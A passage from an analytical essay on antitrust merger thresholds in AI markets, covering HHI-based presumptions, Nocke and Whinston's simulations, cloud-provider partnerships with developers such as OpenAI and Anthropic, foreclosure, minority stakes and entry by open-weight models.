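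The model also predicts how a merger changes the price. Suppose four firms with identical costs each have a quarter of the market, and two of them merge without lowering their costs. The market now has three identical firms. If the elasticity stays at 2, the margin rises from 12.5 to 16.7 percent, and the price rises by 5 percent. The agencies' formula would put the index at 3,750 after the merger, because it assumes that the merged firm keeps half the market. In the model the index rises only to 3,333, because the merged firm cuts its output and its rivals take some of its customers.

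A higher index does not always mean that customers are worse off, even in this model. Nocke and Whinston point out that if the most efficient firm cuts its costs further, total output and the index both rise. An AI company that gained share by offering a cheaper or better product would raise the index in the same way. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about mergers that raise concentration, but not about concentration that comes from growth.

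### Which AI markets the model fits

Cournot's model assumes identical products, a single price, fixed technology, and firms that compete by choosing quantities. Economists also use it for industries in which firms choose their capacity in advance, so it is a reasonable first approximation for rented compute. An hour on a particular Nvidia chip is much the same from one cloud provider to the next, and providers must order chips and build data centres long before they can rent them out. A provider that owns much of the available capacity has a reason to build slowly.

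A large supplier of compute could plausibly keep prices up by limiting capacity, though this description of the market is far from perfect. Large customers negotiate private contracts that last for years, moving software from Nvidia's chips to Google's takes work, and the biggest providers use much of their capacity themselves.

Cournot's equation fits frontier models poorly because the models differ in what they do well, their developers set prices rather than quantities, and much of the competition consists of releasing a better model. The equation's margin is also misleading here because it subtracts only the cost of serving one more request from the price. A developer has to charge well above that cost to pay for training its next model, so a high margin may not indicate much market power.

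Two other common models, the logit and constant-elasticity models, cover differentiated products whose sellers set prices. They still connect a merger's effects to market shares, by assuming that customers who leave one product spread themselves among the others in proportion to those products' shares. That assumption is doubtful for AI. A programmer who gives up one coding model may well choose another that is good at coding, even if its overall share is small. A merger between the developers of those two models would do more harm than one would predict from the change in the index, while a merger between developers with very different customers would do less.

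### Why the change matters more than the level

Nocke and Whinston asked how much a merger must reduce the firms' costs to leave consumers no worse off. In Cournot's model the answer is easy to derive when the merging firms are the same size. Before the merger, each firm ignores the damage that its extra output does to the other's sales. The merged firm takes both into account, so it keeps the old price only if its margin per unit is twice as large as before. If each firm has a share *s*, costs must therefore fall by the fraction

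*s* / (ε − *s*).

Two firms that each hold 10 percent of a market with an elasticity of 2 would need to cut costs by 0.1 / 1.9, or about 5.3 percent. The formula includes the merging firms' shares, which determine the change in the HHI, but no other firm's share, so for a given elasticity the level of the HHI does not affect the required cut. The table shows the largest increase in the HHI that leaves consumers unharmed when two equal firms merge.

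| Elasticity of demand | Costs fall by 3% | Costs fall by 5% | Costs fall by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 45 | 165 |
| 1.5 | 38 | 102 | 372 |
| 2 | 68 | 181 | 661 |
| 2.5 | 106 | 283 | 1,033 |

The agencies' figure of 100 points is about right if the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and a typical merger saves 5 percent, or if the elasticity is 2.5 and it saves 3 percent. With less elastic demand or smaller savings, 100 points is too lenient. The logit model requires somewhat smaller savings. If a firm that raises its own price by 1 percent loses 5 percent of its sales, a merger of two firms with 10 percent of the market each must save just over 3 percent. In all three models Nocke and Whinston studied, the required saving depends on the merging firms' shares and not on how concentrated the rest of the market is.

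Nocke and Whinston then tested the idea on American beer, using demand estimates from an earlier study by Miller and Weinberg. Five brewers in each of 39 local markets gave 390 possible mergers between pairs of firms. For each one, they simulated the new prices and calculated the cost saving needed to protect consumers. An extra 100 points in the change in the index raised the required saving by 2.4 or 3.2 percentage points, depending on the version of the demand model. An extra 1,000 points in the level of the index made almost no difference. More flexible statistical models found some effect of the level, but it was often small and its direction was inconsistent.

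The simulations also give some direct support for a 100-point threshold. If mergers cut costs by 3 percent, almost no merger that added less than 100 points in a market above 1,500 harmed consumers, while nearly all the mergers that the 2010 guidelines presumed harmful did. But roughly two-thirds of the mergers in markets below 1,500, which the guidelines treated as safe, were also harmful. Nocke and Whinston also looked for the best simple rule based only on the change in the index. The best cut-off was about 103 points if mergers cut costs by 2 percent, and between 206 and 269 if they cut costs by 5 percent.

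The right threshold therefore depends on how much mergers usually save, and the evidence on that is thin. The MillerCoors brewing venture greatly reduced shipping costs. Concrete plants bought by a nearby competitor became about 6 percent more productive, although prices still rose. A study of American manufacturing found that mergers increased market power but not the productivity of individual plants, and a study of hospitals found no savings from mergers within the same local market. Nocke and Whinston think a 5 percent saving is optimistic for a typical merger and conclude that the 2010 thresholds were probably too lax.

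This research gives the defenders good support for the 100-point test but little for the 1,800-point one. They could argue that the 1,800-point level guards against collusion, which is easier among a few sellers. Nocke and Whinston accept this possibility but know of no general result connecting the level of the index to the savings needed to offset the risk of collusion, and Wohlleben found in simulations that a stricter presumption did not seem to detect collusion any better. The level may also matter if the aim is to prevent only large price rises, because in a concentrated market fewer rivals remain to replace the output that a merged firm withdraws. The question matters less in practice for AI, because the index always exceeds 1,800 when five or fewer sellers remain.

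The simulations, however, held products fixed and ruled out new entrants, which is much safer to assume for beer than for language models. Nocke and Whinston also simulated mergers between every possible pair of brewers, while real companies propose only the mergers they expect to be profitable and approved.

### What happened to prices after real mergers

Studies of completed mergers avoid some of these assumptions by comparing actual prices before and after a deal. John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, is a prominent advocate of using such studies to justify a stronger presumption. According to Northeastern's *Closing the Gap in Merger Enforcement*, he argues that most mergers in industries with only a few competitors harm competition, so regulators should have a lighter burden of proof when they challenge one. His 2014 book reviewed past mergers and, according to Hovenkamp's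 *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024), found that their effects on prices had been systematically underestimated. A later study by Kwoka suggested that the old safe harbours were too generous, but it drew on only nine mergers.

Michael Vita and David Osinski published a critical review of the book in 2018. Collections of merger studies like this one do not cover a representative sample of mergers. A merger is included only if companies propose it, the agencies let it through or fail to stop it, and a researcher decides to study it. As Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman point out, that decision may depend on press interest, the available data and the chance of publication, so even an average over many published studies can mislead.

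Their own study, *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (2023), tried to avoid this problem by examining a whole class of deals. It covered 50 mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods from 2006 to 2017, each worth at least $280 million, which affected 126 product markets. The average price change was small, between −0.6 and 1.0 percent depending on the method, but results varied widely across markets. NBER's *Mergers in Consumer Packaged Goods and Consumer Prices* reports that in an earlier version of the study, prices fell by at least 2.3 percent in a quarter of the markets and rose by at least 5.3 percent in another quarter.

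The small average price change is evidence against the view that mergers in general raise prices, but not against a rule that sorts mergers. Because outcomes vary so much, a screen that even roughly separated mergers that raise prices from those that lower them would be valuable. The first version of the study found that price changes were correlated with the guidelines' concentration screens, which suggests that the index can partly separate the two. Bhattacharya and colleagues also estimated that the agencies behave as if they challenge only mergers they expect to raise prices by more than about 5 or 6 percent. Stricter enforcement would lower prices and block few mergers that reduce them, but it would give the agencies much more work.

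These results support stricter enforcement more clearly than they support any particular threshold. They also come from products that shops sell at recorded prices, and only from completed mergers, so they cannot show how prices would have changed if the deals the agencies stopped had gone ahead.

### Where the numbers come from

The evidence on prices is therefore too imprecise to answer Shapiro's objection to the 2023 figures. His complaint about *Philadelphia National Bank*, which the agencies cite for their 30 percent test, is also hard to dismiss. The two banks had market shares of roughly 20 and 15 percent, so their merger would have raised the index by about 600 points (2 × 20 × 15), six times the agencies' current threshold of 100.

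In the fullest reply, Hovenkamp notes that the 1963 Court relied on economists who wanted a stricter rule than the one it adopted. Carl Kaysen and Donald Turner had proposed a presumption against mergers that create a firm with 20 percent of the market. George Stigler had also suggested 20 percent, and Jesse Markham 25. The Court did not endorse any of these figures but observed that 30 percent exceeded them all. On this view, the bank merger was an easy case, and the law could also reach mergers that produce smaller shares.

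He also sees the 100-point minimum as the agencies' interpretation of the Court's separate requirement of a significant increase in concentration. The minimum excludes only very small purchases. A firm with 28 percent of the market that buys one with 2 percent adds 112 points, while a firm with 29 percent that buys one with 1 percent adds 58.

Hovenkamp argues that the right threshold is a question of fact, which agencies and courts should revise as evidence improves. He believes that recent research supports 1,800 and may justify an even lower figure, and he criticises the agencies for citing old cases instead of that research. This is a better defence than the one in the guidelines, but it also makes the figures easier for merging firms' economists to dispute. Hovenkamp has changed his mind. In *Herbert Hovenkamp on Revising the Merger Guidelines*, comments from before the 2010 revision,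 he called the same 1,800 and 100 figures too aggressive because the agencies routinely allowed mergers above them. He added that the index "creates an illusion of precision" when the concern is collusion.

The research he cites also supports the 1,800-point threshold less than he suggests. Nocke and Whinston argue for a stricter limit on the change in the index and against relying on its level. Their results support a limit on the change of roughly 100 to 200 points in markets like beer, if mergers cut costs by 2 or 3 percent. The agencies' 100-point limit is at the strict end of that range.

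That range also depends on how the agencies draw the market. Nocke and Whinston chose their figures to suit the fairly broad markets that the government usually alleges in court, such as all beer, even where the hypothetical monopolist test would allow narrower ones. In a narrower market, the merging firms have larger shares, so the merger raises the index more. But customers can also switch more easily to products outside that market, so demand is more elastic and the index can rise further before the merger harms consumers. A 150-point increase in a market for all rented AI compute could therefore be more worrying than the same increase in a market for one type of chip in one region.

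## The case that the thresholds miss ties between cloud providers and AI developers

The research that supports a 100-point limit covers mergers between competitors, such as two brewers. Some of the largest deals in AI instead connect a cloud provider with a model developer that rents the provider's computers. Critics think these deals can harm competition as much as a merger between rivals, even though they may leave the Herfindahl index unchanged.

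Diana Moss (2024), in *Is Merger Enforcement Keeping Up With the Cloud?*, argues that antitrust analysis tends to examine markets one at a time and can therefore overlook companies that work at several levels of the cloud industry. Moss directs competition policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank. She reports that the eight largest cloud providers made about 1,100 acquisitions between 1995 and 2022, about 480 of them involving cloud assets. Between 2001 and 2021, US antitrust agencies challenged an average of 2 percent of the deals they took up in data processing and hosting, compared with about 15 percent across all sectors. The low rate could mean most of the deals were harmless, but it has also left the agencies with little experience of the industry.

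Lina Khan, then FTC chair, made a related argument in 2023 when she warned that the few companies that control cloud services and computing power could use them to "exclude or discriminate against downstream rivals". Her remark appears in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The study draws on the companies' internal documents and contains most of the public evidence for the critics' view.

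### Why the index stays still

Suppose four firms sell cloud compute, with shares of 40, 30, 15 and 15 percent, and four others develop frontier models, with shares of 30, 30, 25 and 15 percent. The HHI is 2,950 for compute and 2,650 for models. The largest cloud provider, which has no models of its own, then buys a developer with a 30 percent share. The HHI doesn't change in either market, as in any purely vertical merger. In 1982 the Justice Department considered such mergers less likely than horizontal ones to cause problems, but not always harmless.

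Concentration may still rise later. Suppose the merged firm denies compute to the developer with 15 percent, which then fails and loses all its customers to the merged firm. The remaining shares would be 45, 30 and 25 percent, and the index for models would rise by 900 points to 3,550. Buying the smaller developer outright would have added the same 900 points (2 × 30 × 15), and the agencies would have presumed that purchase unlawful. This case is extreme because some of the customers would probably choose other developers. If the failed developer's customers instead split among the remaining firms in proportion to those firms' shares, the index would still rise by about 700 points.

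### Cutting rivals off from compute

Economists call it foreclosure when a firm refuses to supply its rivals or supplies them on worse terms. Guideline 5 of the Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines covers mergers that would let a firm do this with a product its rivals need. A cloud provider could foreclose a competing developer without turning it away, by putting it at the back of the queue for new chips, offering it less reliable service or withholding technical information. In its 2023 decision on the gene-sequencing company Illumina, a federal appeals court accepted that foreclosure can be as subtle as late deliveries or reduced support.

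The agencies examine whether the merged firm could foreclose rivals and whether it would gain by doing so. Its ability depends on how badly rivals need the product and how easily they could replace it. Its incentive depends largely on how closely it competes with them.

Hypothetical figures show how a merger can change that incentive. A cloud provider earns $400 million a year in profit from renting compute to an independent developer. If the provider refused to continue, the developer would lose $2 billion in sales while it looked for another supplier. Before the merger, the provider would gain nothing from refusing and would lose its $400 million. After merging with a competing developer, it would also win some of the lost sales. If it won 40 percent of them and kept 60 cents of each dollar as profit, it would gain $480 million, more than the $400 million it gave up. At 30 percent, it would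 gain only $360 million, so refusing would lose it money.

The result depends on which models customers see as close substitutes and on how much spare capacity other cloud providers have. If the developer can quickly rent elsewhere, it loses few sales and the provider loses a valuable customer. The change in HHI does not measure either factor.

The FTC's staff found evidence that spare capacity was scarce. In 2023 one of the three cloud providers wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. Developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips that year, and Microsoft and Amazon told investors in 2024 that demand exceeded their capacity. The scarcity makes foreclosure more plausible, but the staff did not find that any provider had withheld compute to protect a partner.

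Market shares can help establish the merged firm's ability to foreclose rivals. A draft of the 2023 guidelines treated a vertical merger as unlawful if the firm had more than 50 percent of an input that rivals used. According to PYMNTS (2024), the agencies dropped this rule and instead required monopoly power over an input that matters to competition. They kept a weaker version in an endnote, which says they will generally infer monopoly power from a share above 50 percent unless other evidence contradicts it. They would still have to consider the merged firm's incentive to foreclose. Moss puts Amazon's share of the cloud market at 32 percent in 2024, Microsoft's at 23 and Google's at 10, so the inference would not help the agencies unless they defined a much narrower market. They could also bring a case at a lower share by showing that rivals depended heavily on the provider.

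In 1982 the Justice Department had a different concern, that vertical mergers might force newcomers to enter two markets at once. It was unlikely to object if independent suppliers could still serve two new plants of efficient size. For AI, this would mean checking whether cloud providers without competing models had enough capacity for two new frontier developers. To object, the Department also required an index above 1,800 in the market that newcomers wanted to enter. It used the index to judge whether that market was vulnerable, although the merger did not change the index.

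Merging companies often reply that foreclosure would ruin their reputation. *Vertical Merger Enforcement in the Draft Merger Guidelines* (Salop and Sturiale, 2023) objects that courts accepted this argument too readily when they allowed UnitedHealth to buy Change Healthcare and Microsoft to buy Activision. The agencies now say they will give little weight to speculative claims about reputation. The argument has some force for cloud providers, because thousands of business customers would notice if one of them suddenly lost its servers, but it is much weaker when the harm consists of small delays and quality differences that outsiders cannot see.

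A vertical merger can also lower prices. An independent developer pays the cloud provider's profit margin on compute and then adds its own. A merged firm pays only what the compute costs to supply, so it may earn more by charging less for its models. The agencies check whether the merged firm would use more of its own compute and whether a contract could achieve the same saving. AI firms could find it difficult to show that a merger is necessary, because a contract can deliver at least part of the saving. The FTC's staff found that some developers already received discounts from their cloud partners well beyond those the providers advertised.

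### Seeing rivals' plans

A cloud provider knows how much computing capacity a developer has ordered from it and for how long. If it also sells access to the developer's models, it can see how many customers use them. In Guideline 5, the agencies treat a merged firm's greater access to its rivals' confidential information as a separate harm, which can occur even if the firm never refuses to supply anyone.

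The merged firm might use a rival's information to copy a planned product or release its own version first. Rivals that expect this have less reason to invest, or may move to a supplier that suits them less well. The information can also help firms avoid competing with one another, because each can quickly see what the others are doing.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all run platforms that offer customers models from many developers, including their own. The FTC found that at least one of them compared the use of its own models with the use of other companies' models and made business decisions based on the comparison. Such data can cover any developer on the platform, including those that have no partnership with the provider. Microsoft's catalogue had nearly 1,700 models in 2024.

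A cloud provider gets much of this knowledge from being a supplier, though, and one that develops its own models can already misuse it. A merger would make the problem worse mainly if it gave the provider new information, or a much stronger model business that could profit from what the provider knew. The agencies would have to prove that difference in a Section 7 case.

### Removing a likely entrant

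A cloud provider that buys a model developer might otherwise have built a competing model. It has the computers, the money and many business customers. If it would have become an important competitor, the merger prevents concentration from falling, but the index does not measure this effect.

In 1982, the Justice Department distinguished two ways a firm that might enter a market can help customers. Existing sellers may keep prices down because they fear it will enter, or it may enter and take business from them. The Department used the same standard for both. The example below applies that standard to the hypothetical purchase of a developer with 30 percent of the market.

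| Factor | When the Department was unlikely to sue | The imaginary purchase |
|---|---|---|
| HHI in the developer's market | 1,800 or less | 2,650 |
| Entry by firms without special advantages | Easy | Difficult, since one leading model could cost about $1 billion to train in 2024 |
| Other firms with a similar advantage in entering | Three or more | Two, if only the other large cloud providers qualify |
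| Developer's market share | 5 percent or less | 30 percent |

The Department was likely to challenge a merger that met the other conditions if the target had at least 20 percent of the market, so it would probably have challenged this one. Between 5 and 20 percent, a challenge became more likely as the share rose. The Department was lenient toward purchases of very small firms because a strong buyer might turn one into a serious competitor, which could help customers almost as much as a new entrant would. Under this standard, a cloud provider could probably have bought a developer with an excellent new model and 3 percent of sales.

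Merging firms would probably dispute the number of other likely entrants. Chip makers and large software companies might also be able to train a frontier model. If three of them could do so as easily as the buyer, the Department would probably have let the deal through. But the Department made an exception when there was particularly strong evidence that the buyer would enter. It would then estimate how large the buyer would have become and treat the deal much like a horizontal merger. If the cloud provider projected a 10 percent share in its own plans, buying the developer with 30 percent would count as an increase of 600 points instead of zero.

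The largest cloud providers fit this standard awkwardly because they already develop AI models. The index would reflect that overlap, but only based on current sales. A provider whose models had 1 percent of the market would add 60 points to the index by buying a developer with 30 percent, even if it had planned to expand to 10 percent within a few years.

The FTC's staff found mixed evidence on whether these partnerships reduce competition. Executives at one cloud provider agreed that spending twice on generative AI made little sense when the company had already invested in its partner, which suggests that a partnership can replace a competing product. Another document described a partnership as a bridge until the provider's own model became competitive. If so, the deal may have helped the provider enter the market.

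### Guidelines 4, 5 and 6

The agencies now address these harms in three of their 2023 guidelines, and one deal can fall under all three. Moss expects cloud mergers to raise concerns under each.

| Guideline | Harm | What the agencies look for | Role of market shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The loss of a potential entrant | A reasonable probability that one of the firms would have entered the other's market | The market must already be concentrated |
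| 5 | Restricted access to a product that rivals need, or exposure of their confidential information | For restricted access, the ability and incentive to limit supply | A share above 50 percent of the needed product suggests monopoly power |
| 6 | A dominant firm protecting its position or extending it to another market | Existing dominance, and a merger that would strengthen or spread it | Shares can help to prove dominance, but there is no fixed threshold |

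Guideline 4 addresses the same problem as the 1982 standard but includes no assurance that purchases of small firms will go unchallenged. Guideline 5 probably suits the purchase of a model developer best, since it does not require the cloud provider to be dominant. Guideline 6 would matter more if the provider already dominated cloud compute and wanted the developer's models to keep customers from leaving.

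None of these guidelines offers a shortcut like the structural presumption. The critics' complaint is therefore strongest when it concerns the work and evidence needed to challenge a deal. The agencies can already challenge a deal that leaves the index unchanged, but they have to investigate it in detail first, and they choose which deals to investigate partly based on concentration.

### The terms of three partnerships

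Cloud providers have mostly bought minority stakes in leading AI developers and signed long contracts with them instead of acquiring them. The FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic to hand over documents in January 2024 and published its staff's findings a year later. The table gives terms public by January 2025, which later funding rounds and contracts may have changed.

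| Term | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | Up to $2.55 billion |
| Financial interest | Type of stake undisclosed; profit share reportedly capped at $92 billion | Non-voting shares | Non-voting shares |
| Developer's spending commitment | "Billions" of dollars | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion invested | At least $3 billion |
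| Other ties | Microsoft as exclusive cloud provider; observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024 | Joint work on Amazon's AI chips; Claude models sold through Amazon's cloud | Claude models sold through Google's cloud |

Much of the money went back to the investors. Anthropic's reported spending commitment to Google was larger than Google's reported investment, and its first commitment to Amazon, $4 billion over five years, equaled Amazon's first investment. The staff called this circular spending. It reduced the investor's risk, and one provider noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the computers to other customers or use them itself. One company said publicly that separate teams handled investments and cloud contracts, but documents from several companies suggested that they saw the two as linked.

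The staff kept many other terms anonymous to protect trade secrets. At least one provider received advance notice of its partner's important decisions. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on the provider's cloud. One provider saw its partner's revenue figures every week. A document described one partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" that showed what infrastructure AI would need. Providers also gained access to model designs and training methods, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's model outputs.

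These ties can make it hard for a developer to switch cloud providers. Anthropic would have to rewrite some of its software to move from Amazon's chips to another company's, and Amazon does not let other data centres use its chips. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. A rival cloud provider could therefore lose the chance to win a very large customer, even though there has been no merger and the contract has not changed the cloud market's HHI.

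The staff did not assess whether the partnerships were legal or had reduced competition, and they collected no information from rival developers or cloud providers. The report is therefore better evidence of the contracts' terms than of their effect on competition. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from part of the report, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025), a law firm analysis, described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

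### Measuring a minority stake

Section 7 covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares, so a stake can be unlawful without giving the buyer control. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 11* identifies three main concerns: an investor may influence its rival, learn its secrets, or compete less hard because it shares in the rival's profits. It adds that even nonvoting shares may sometimes let an investor delay or discourage a competitive move, but it gives no formula or threshold.

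Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, developed a framework for measuring such effects, which leads to a modified HHI. The simplest version adds a silent stake to Cournot's model. Firm 1 receives a fraction β of firm 2's profits but has no influence over it. When firm 1 sells more and the market price falls, firm 2 earns less on its own sales, and firm 1 now bears the fraction β of that loss. It therefore stops expanding earlier, when

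(*P* − *c*₁) / *P* = (*s*₁ + β*s*₂) / ε.

Firm 2 behaves as before. Averaging the margins as in the basic model gives

average margin = (*H* + β*s*₁*s*₂) / ε.

A silent stake of β in a rival has the same effect on the average margin as an increase of β*s*₁*s*₂ in the Herfindahl index, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two firms' market shares. If the investor has 30 percent of the market, its rival has 25 percent and the stake is 14 percent, the modified index rises by 0.14 × 30 × 25 = 105 points. A full merger of the two firms would add 1,500 points.

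Control changes the result dramatically. If the investor can run the rival entirely in its own interest, the increase becomes (β + 1/β)*s*₁*s*₂.

| Stake in the rival | Increase if the stake is silent | Increase if the investor has full control |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 105 | 5,462 |
| 25% | 188 | 3,188 |
| 50% | 375 | 1,875 |
| 100% | 750 | 1,500 |

With full control, a small stake does more harm than a large one. The investor keeps all the extra profit its own firm earns when the rival holds back, but bears only a small part of the rival's losses. In practice, other shareholders would object to this, so the figures in the last column are extremes. Real stakes can still combine a financial interest with influence. The FTC cites two private equity firms, Carlyle and Riverstone, which held half of the company that controlled the energy firm Magellan and then acquired 22.6 percent of Magellan's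 rival Kinder Morgan. They had representatives on both boards, could veto some of Magellan's decisions and had access to both firms' confidential information. The Commission concluded that this was enough to violate Section 7.

The silent stake of 14 percent would add just over 100 points to the modified index, but this has no legal consequence because the agencies apply their thresholds to the ordinary index. The modified index depends heavily on the investor's own market share. A cloud provider with 5 percent of the market for models and a 14 percent stake in a developer with 25 percent would add only about 18 points. Yet the stake might have its largest effect on such a provider, by discouraging it from developing a better model of its own.

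The formula also does not cover foreclosure, where a small stake should reduce the concern. In the earlier example, refusing to supply a rival developer cost the cloud provider $400 million and brought its own developer $480 million. An investor with a silent 14 percent stake would receive only about $67 million of that gain. Refusing would be unprofitable unless the provider also earned a great deal from selling extra compute to its partner or from a share of its partner's revenue.

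### Partnerships that fund new rivals

Defenders of the partnerships reply that these deals have made the market for models more competitive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the figure would reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few start-ups can raise such sums from ordinary investors. Besides money, the cloud partners supplied engineers, discounted computing and access to business customers. At least one company in the FTC's study thought that only a few developers could advance beyond the best existing models and that partnerships were an important way to obtain enough compute.

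This benefit can easily outweigh the effect of a silent stake. Suppose three developers have 40, 35 and 25 percent of the market, which gives an index of 3,450. The second, a cloud provider, funds a newcomer in return for a silent 14 percent stake. If the newcomer wins 20 percent of the market, taking customers from the others in proportion to their size, the shares become 32, 28, 20 and 20 percent and the index falls to 2,608. The stake adds 78 points to the modified index, bringing it to 2,686, still well below the starting level. If the provider later bought the newcomer outright, the ordinary index would rise to 3,728, above the starting level.

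The partnerships may also increase competition in chips. At least one cloud provider wanted to keep a leading developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips, and developers' feedback helped providers improve their chip designs. Anthropic's use of both Amazon and Google suggests that a partnership does not always tie a developer to one supplier.

The credit the partnerships deserve depends on what the developers could have obtained without them. The FTC's staff found that cloud providers were by far the largest source of money and computing for OpenAI and Anthropic, but could not tell whether either developer could have obtained both on less restrictive terms. If other investors would have paid for the same computers, the exclusivity and access to confidential information harmed competition unnecessarily. Otherwise, blocking the deals might have left customers with fewer frontier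 models to choose from.

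## The case that concentration misleads in AI and that scale brings savings

Critics of the cloud partnerships think the thresholds let too many deals through. Trade associations, free-market researchers and some economists think the thresholds flag too many. They think market shares in AI go out of date too quickly to predict a merger's effects, and that larger developers can achieve savings that the Herfindahl index does not measure.

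ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) sets out this view. ACT is a trade association whose members include small technology companies that larger ones might buy, so it has a direct interest in easier mergers. It argues that a leading AI product may fall behind within months, and that concentration and short-term prices are therefore a misleading basis for policy. It draws on academic critics such as Daniel Spulber, who considers antitrust policy too focused on static price competition, and Fausto Gernone and David Teece, who judge AI companies by their access to data, talent and compute.

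Ted Bolema makes a more legal objection in *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Bolema thinks the agencies have returned to the approach of the 1960s, when the Supreme Court ruled against a brewery merger that created a firm with 4.5 percent of the market. He wants them to ask whether a merger leaves consumers better or worse off. But his account of the thresholds is inaccurate. He leaves out the requirement that a merger raise the index by more than 100 points, and he writes that the 2010 guidelines did not use a structural approach, although they contained a presumption against mergers that raised the index by more than 200 points to a level above 2,500.

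### Shares that change quickly

ACT supports its claim that leads are short-lived with Stanford University's AI Index, which mainly tracks technical progress. ACT gives no market share figures. A developer can lose first place on a benchmark and still keep its customers, so the claim needs a separate test.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, has published estimates of how businesses divide their spending on language models. The estimates rest partly on surveys and leave out consumer spending. The table adds calculations of how many points these three firms alone contribute to the HHI and how much the HHI would have risen if Google had bought Anthropic.

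| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | HHI from these three firms | Increase if Google bought Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% | 2,693 | 168 |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | 12% | 1,876 | 576 |
| 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 2,770 | 1,680 |

ACT is right that positions change fast. Anthropic more than tripled its share in two years and overtook OpenAI, whose share fell by almost half. But the index stayed above 1,800 throughout, and the three firms' combined share rose from 69 to 88 percent. The hypothetical purchase would have met the agencies' thresholds every year. If the 2023 shares were misleading, it was because they made the deal look much less serious than it would have looked two years later.

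The agencies have long accepted that past market shares can mislead. In their 1992 *Horizontal Merger Guidelines*, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to consider "reasonably predictable" effects of changes in the market. This helps a company that can show its share is about to fall, but does little for one that can show only that nobody knows who will lead next year.

The same guidelines gave each firm an equal share in markets where all firms were equally likely to win future sales. Five developers with equal prospects would each be assigned 20 percent, and a merger between any two would add 800 points to the index. Rapid changes in leadership therefore don't make mergers harmless when only a few companies can compete to lead. Such changes do make collusion less likely, and in 1982 the Justice Department treated stable shares among the leading firms as a possible sign of weak competition.

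### Entry and open-weight models

The critics' argument is stronger if new competitors can enter the market easily. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make easy entry more plausible. If a leading developer raised its prices, some customers could rent computers and run a free model instead. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a senior Google engineer similarly claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers.

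Vipra and Korinek (2023) disagreed in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a Brookings Institution working paper. They expected intense competition among less capable models but high barriers to entry at the frontier, where developers need scarce chips, data and staff. They cited research showing that small models trained on a leading model's answers could imitate it on general questions but lacked its breadth and depth.

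Open-weight developers have since become stronger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model. Prices have also fallen sharply. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell roughly 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Better chips and software would have reduced costs even without much competition, so this fall does not prove that open-weight models restrained the leading developers. Open-weight models probably do restrain prices for routine work, but they give less protection to customers who need the best available model, because they still trail it by some months.

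Under the agencies' test for entry, new competition must be timely, likely and sufficient to undo the harm from a merger. The 1992 guidelines set out this test, and the 2023 guidelines largely keep it. In 1992 "timely" generally meant within two years of initial planning. A well-funded AI developer might manage that. xAI, founded in 2023, had a model near the frontier by early 2025.

The more a newcomer must sell to cover its costs, the less likely it is to enter. Suppose a frontier developer needs sales of $8 billion a year in a market worth $60 billion. The agencies typically assumed that a harmful merger would open up sales equal to about 5 percent of the market, here $3 billion, which is too little. But they also counted the newcomer's likely share of future growth. If the market grew to $100 billion and the newcomer won an eighth of the growth, it would gain another $5 billion, bringing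 its sales to the $8 billion it needs.

Fast growth gives merging AI companies a good argument that others will enter the market. That argument would fail if established firms controlled so many of the available chips that a newcomer could not expand. In 1982 the Justice Department also warned that entry is harder where it requires scarce skills or specialised, long-lived assets, which fairly describes training frontier models.

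### Slow reviews and start-ups that need a buyer

ACT's other main complaint is delay. More than 90 percent of venture-backed start-ups that let their investors cash out do so through an acquisition, according to a study it cites. If investors doubt that the agencies will allow a sale, they have less reason to fund the company. ACT also cites figures from the law firm Dechert showing that the average significant US merger investigation lasted 12.3 months in 2025, up from 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016.

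The averages cover only the few mergers that the agencies investigate closely. Dechert's review reports in its title that the number of investigations "neared record lows" in 2025. The agencies sued to block none of the 41 deals in Snyder's study of the largest technology companies. ACT could reply that companies avoided riskier deals or restructured them, but it doesn't show how often this happened.

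ACT's examples also concern timing more than concentration thresholds. Verisk, a data company that serves insurers, abandoned its purchase of the software firm AccuLynx in December 2025 because the FTC had not finished its review before the deal's deadline. ACT does not show that the Herfindahl index caused the delay. It also lists CoreWeave's purchase of Core Scientific, a data centre company, among completed deals that benefited AI, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected that deal in October 2025. AMD's purchase of the server designer ZT Systems is a more persuasive example, since it helped AMD offer complete AI systems in competition with Nvidia.

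Most start-ups have so few sales that selling to a larger company barely raises the index. Merger law has a narrow exception, the failing firm defence, for a start-up that is large enough to trigger the presumption but close to collapse. Under the 1992 guidelines, the defence applied only if the company could neither pay its debts in the near future nor reorganise in bankruptcy, it had looked in good faith for a less harmful buyer, and its assets would otherwise have left the market. Any offer above the assets' liquidation value counted as a reasonable alternative. An AI developer with valuable chips and engineers would probably receive such an offer, so it could not use the defence simply because the market leader would pay more.

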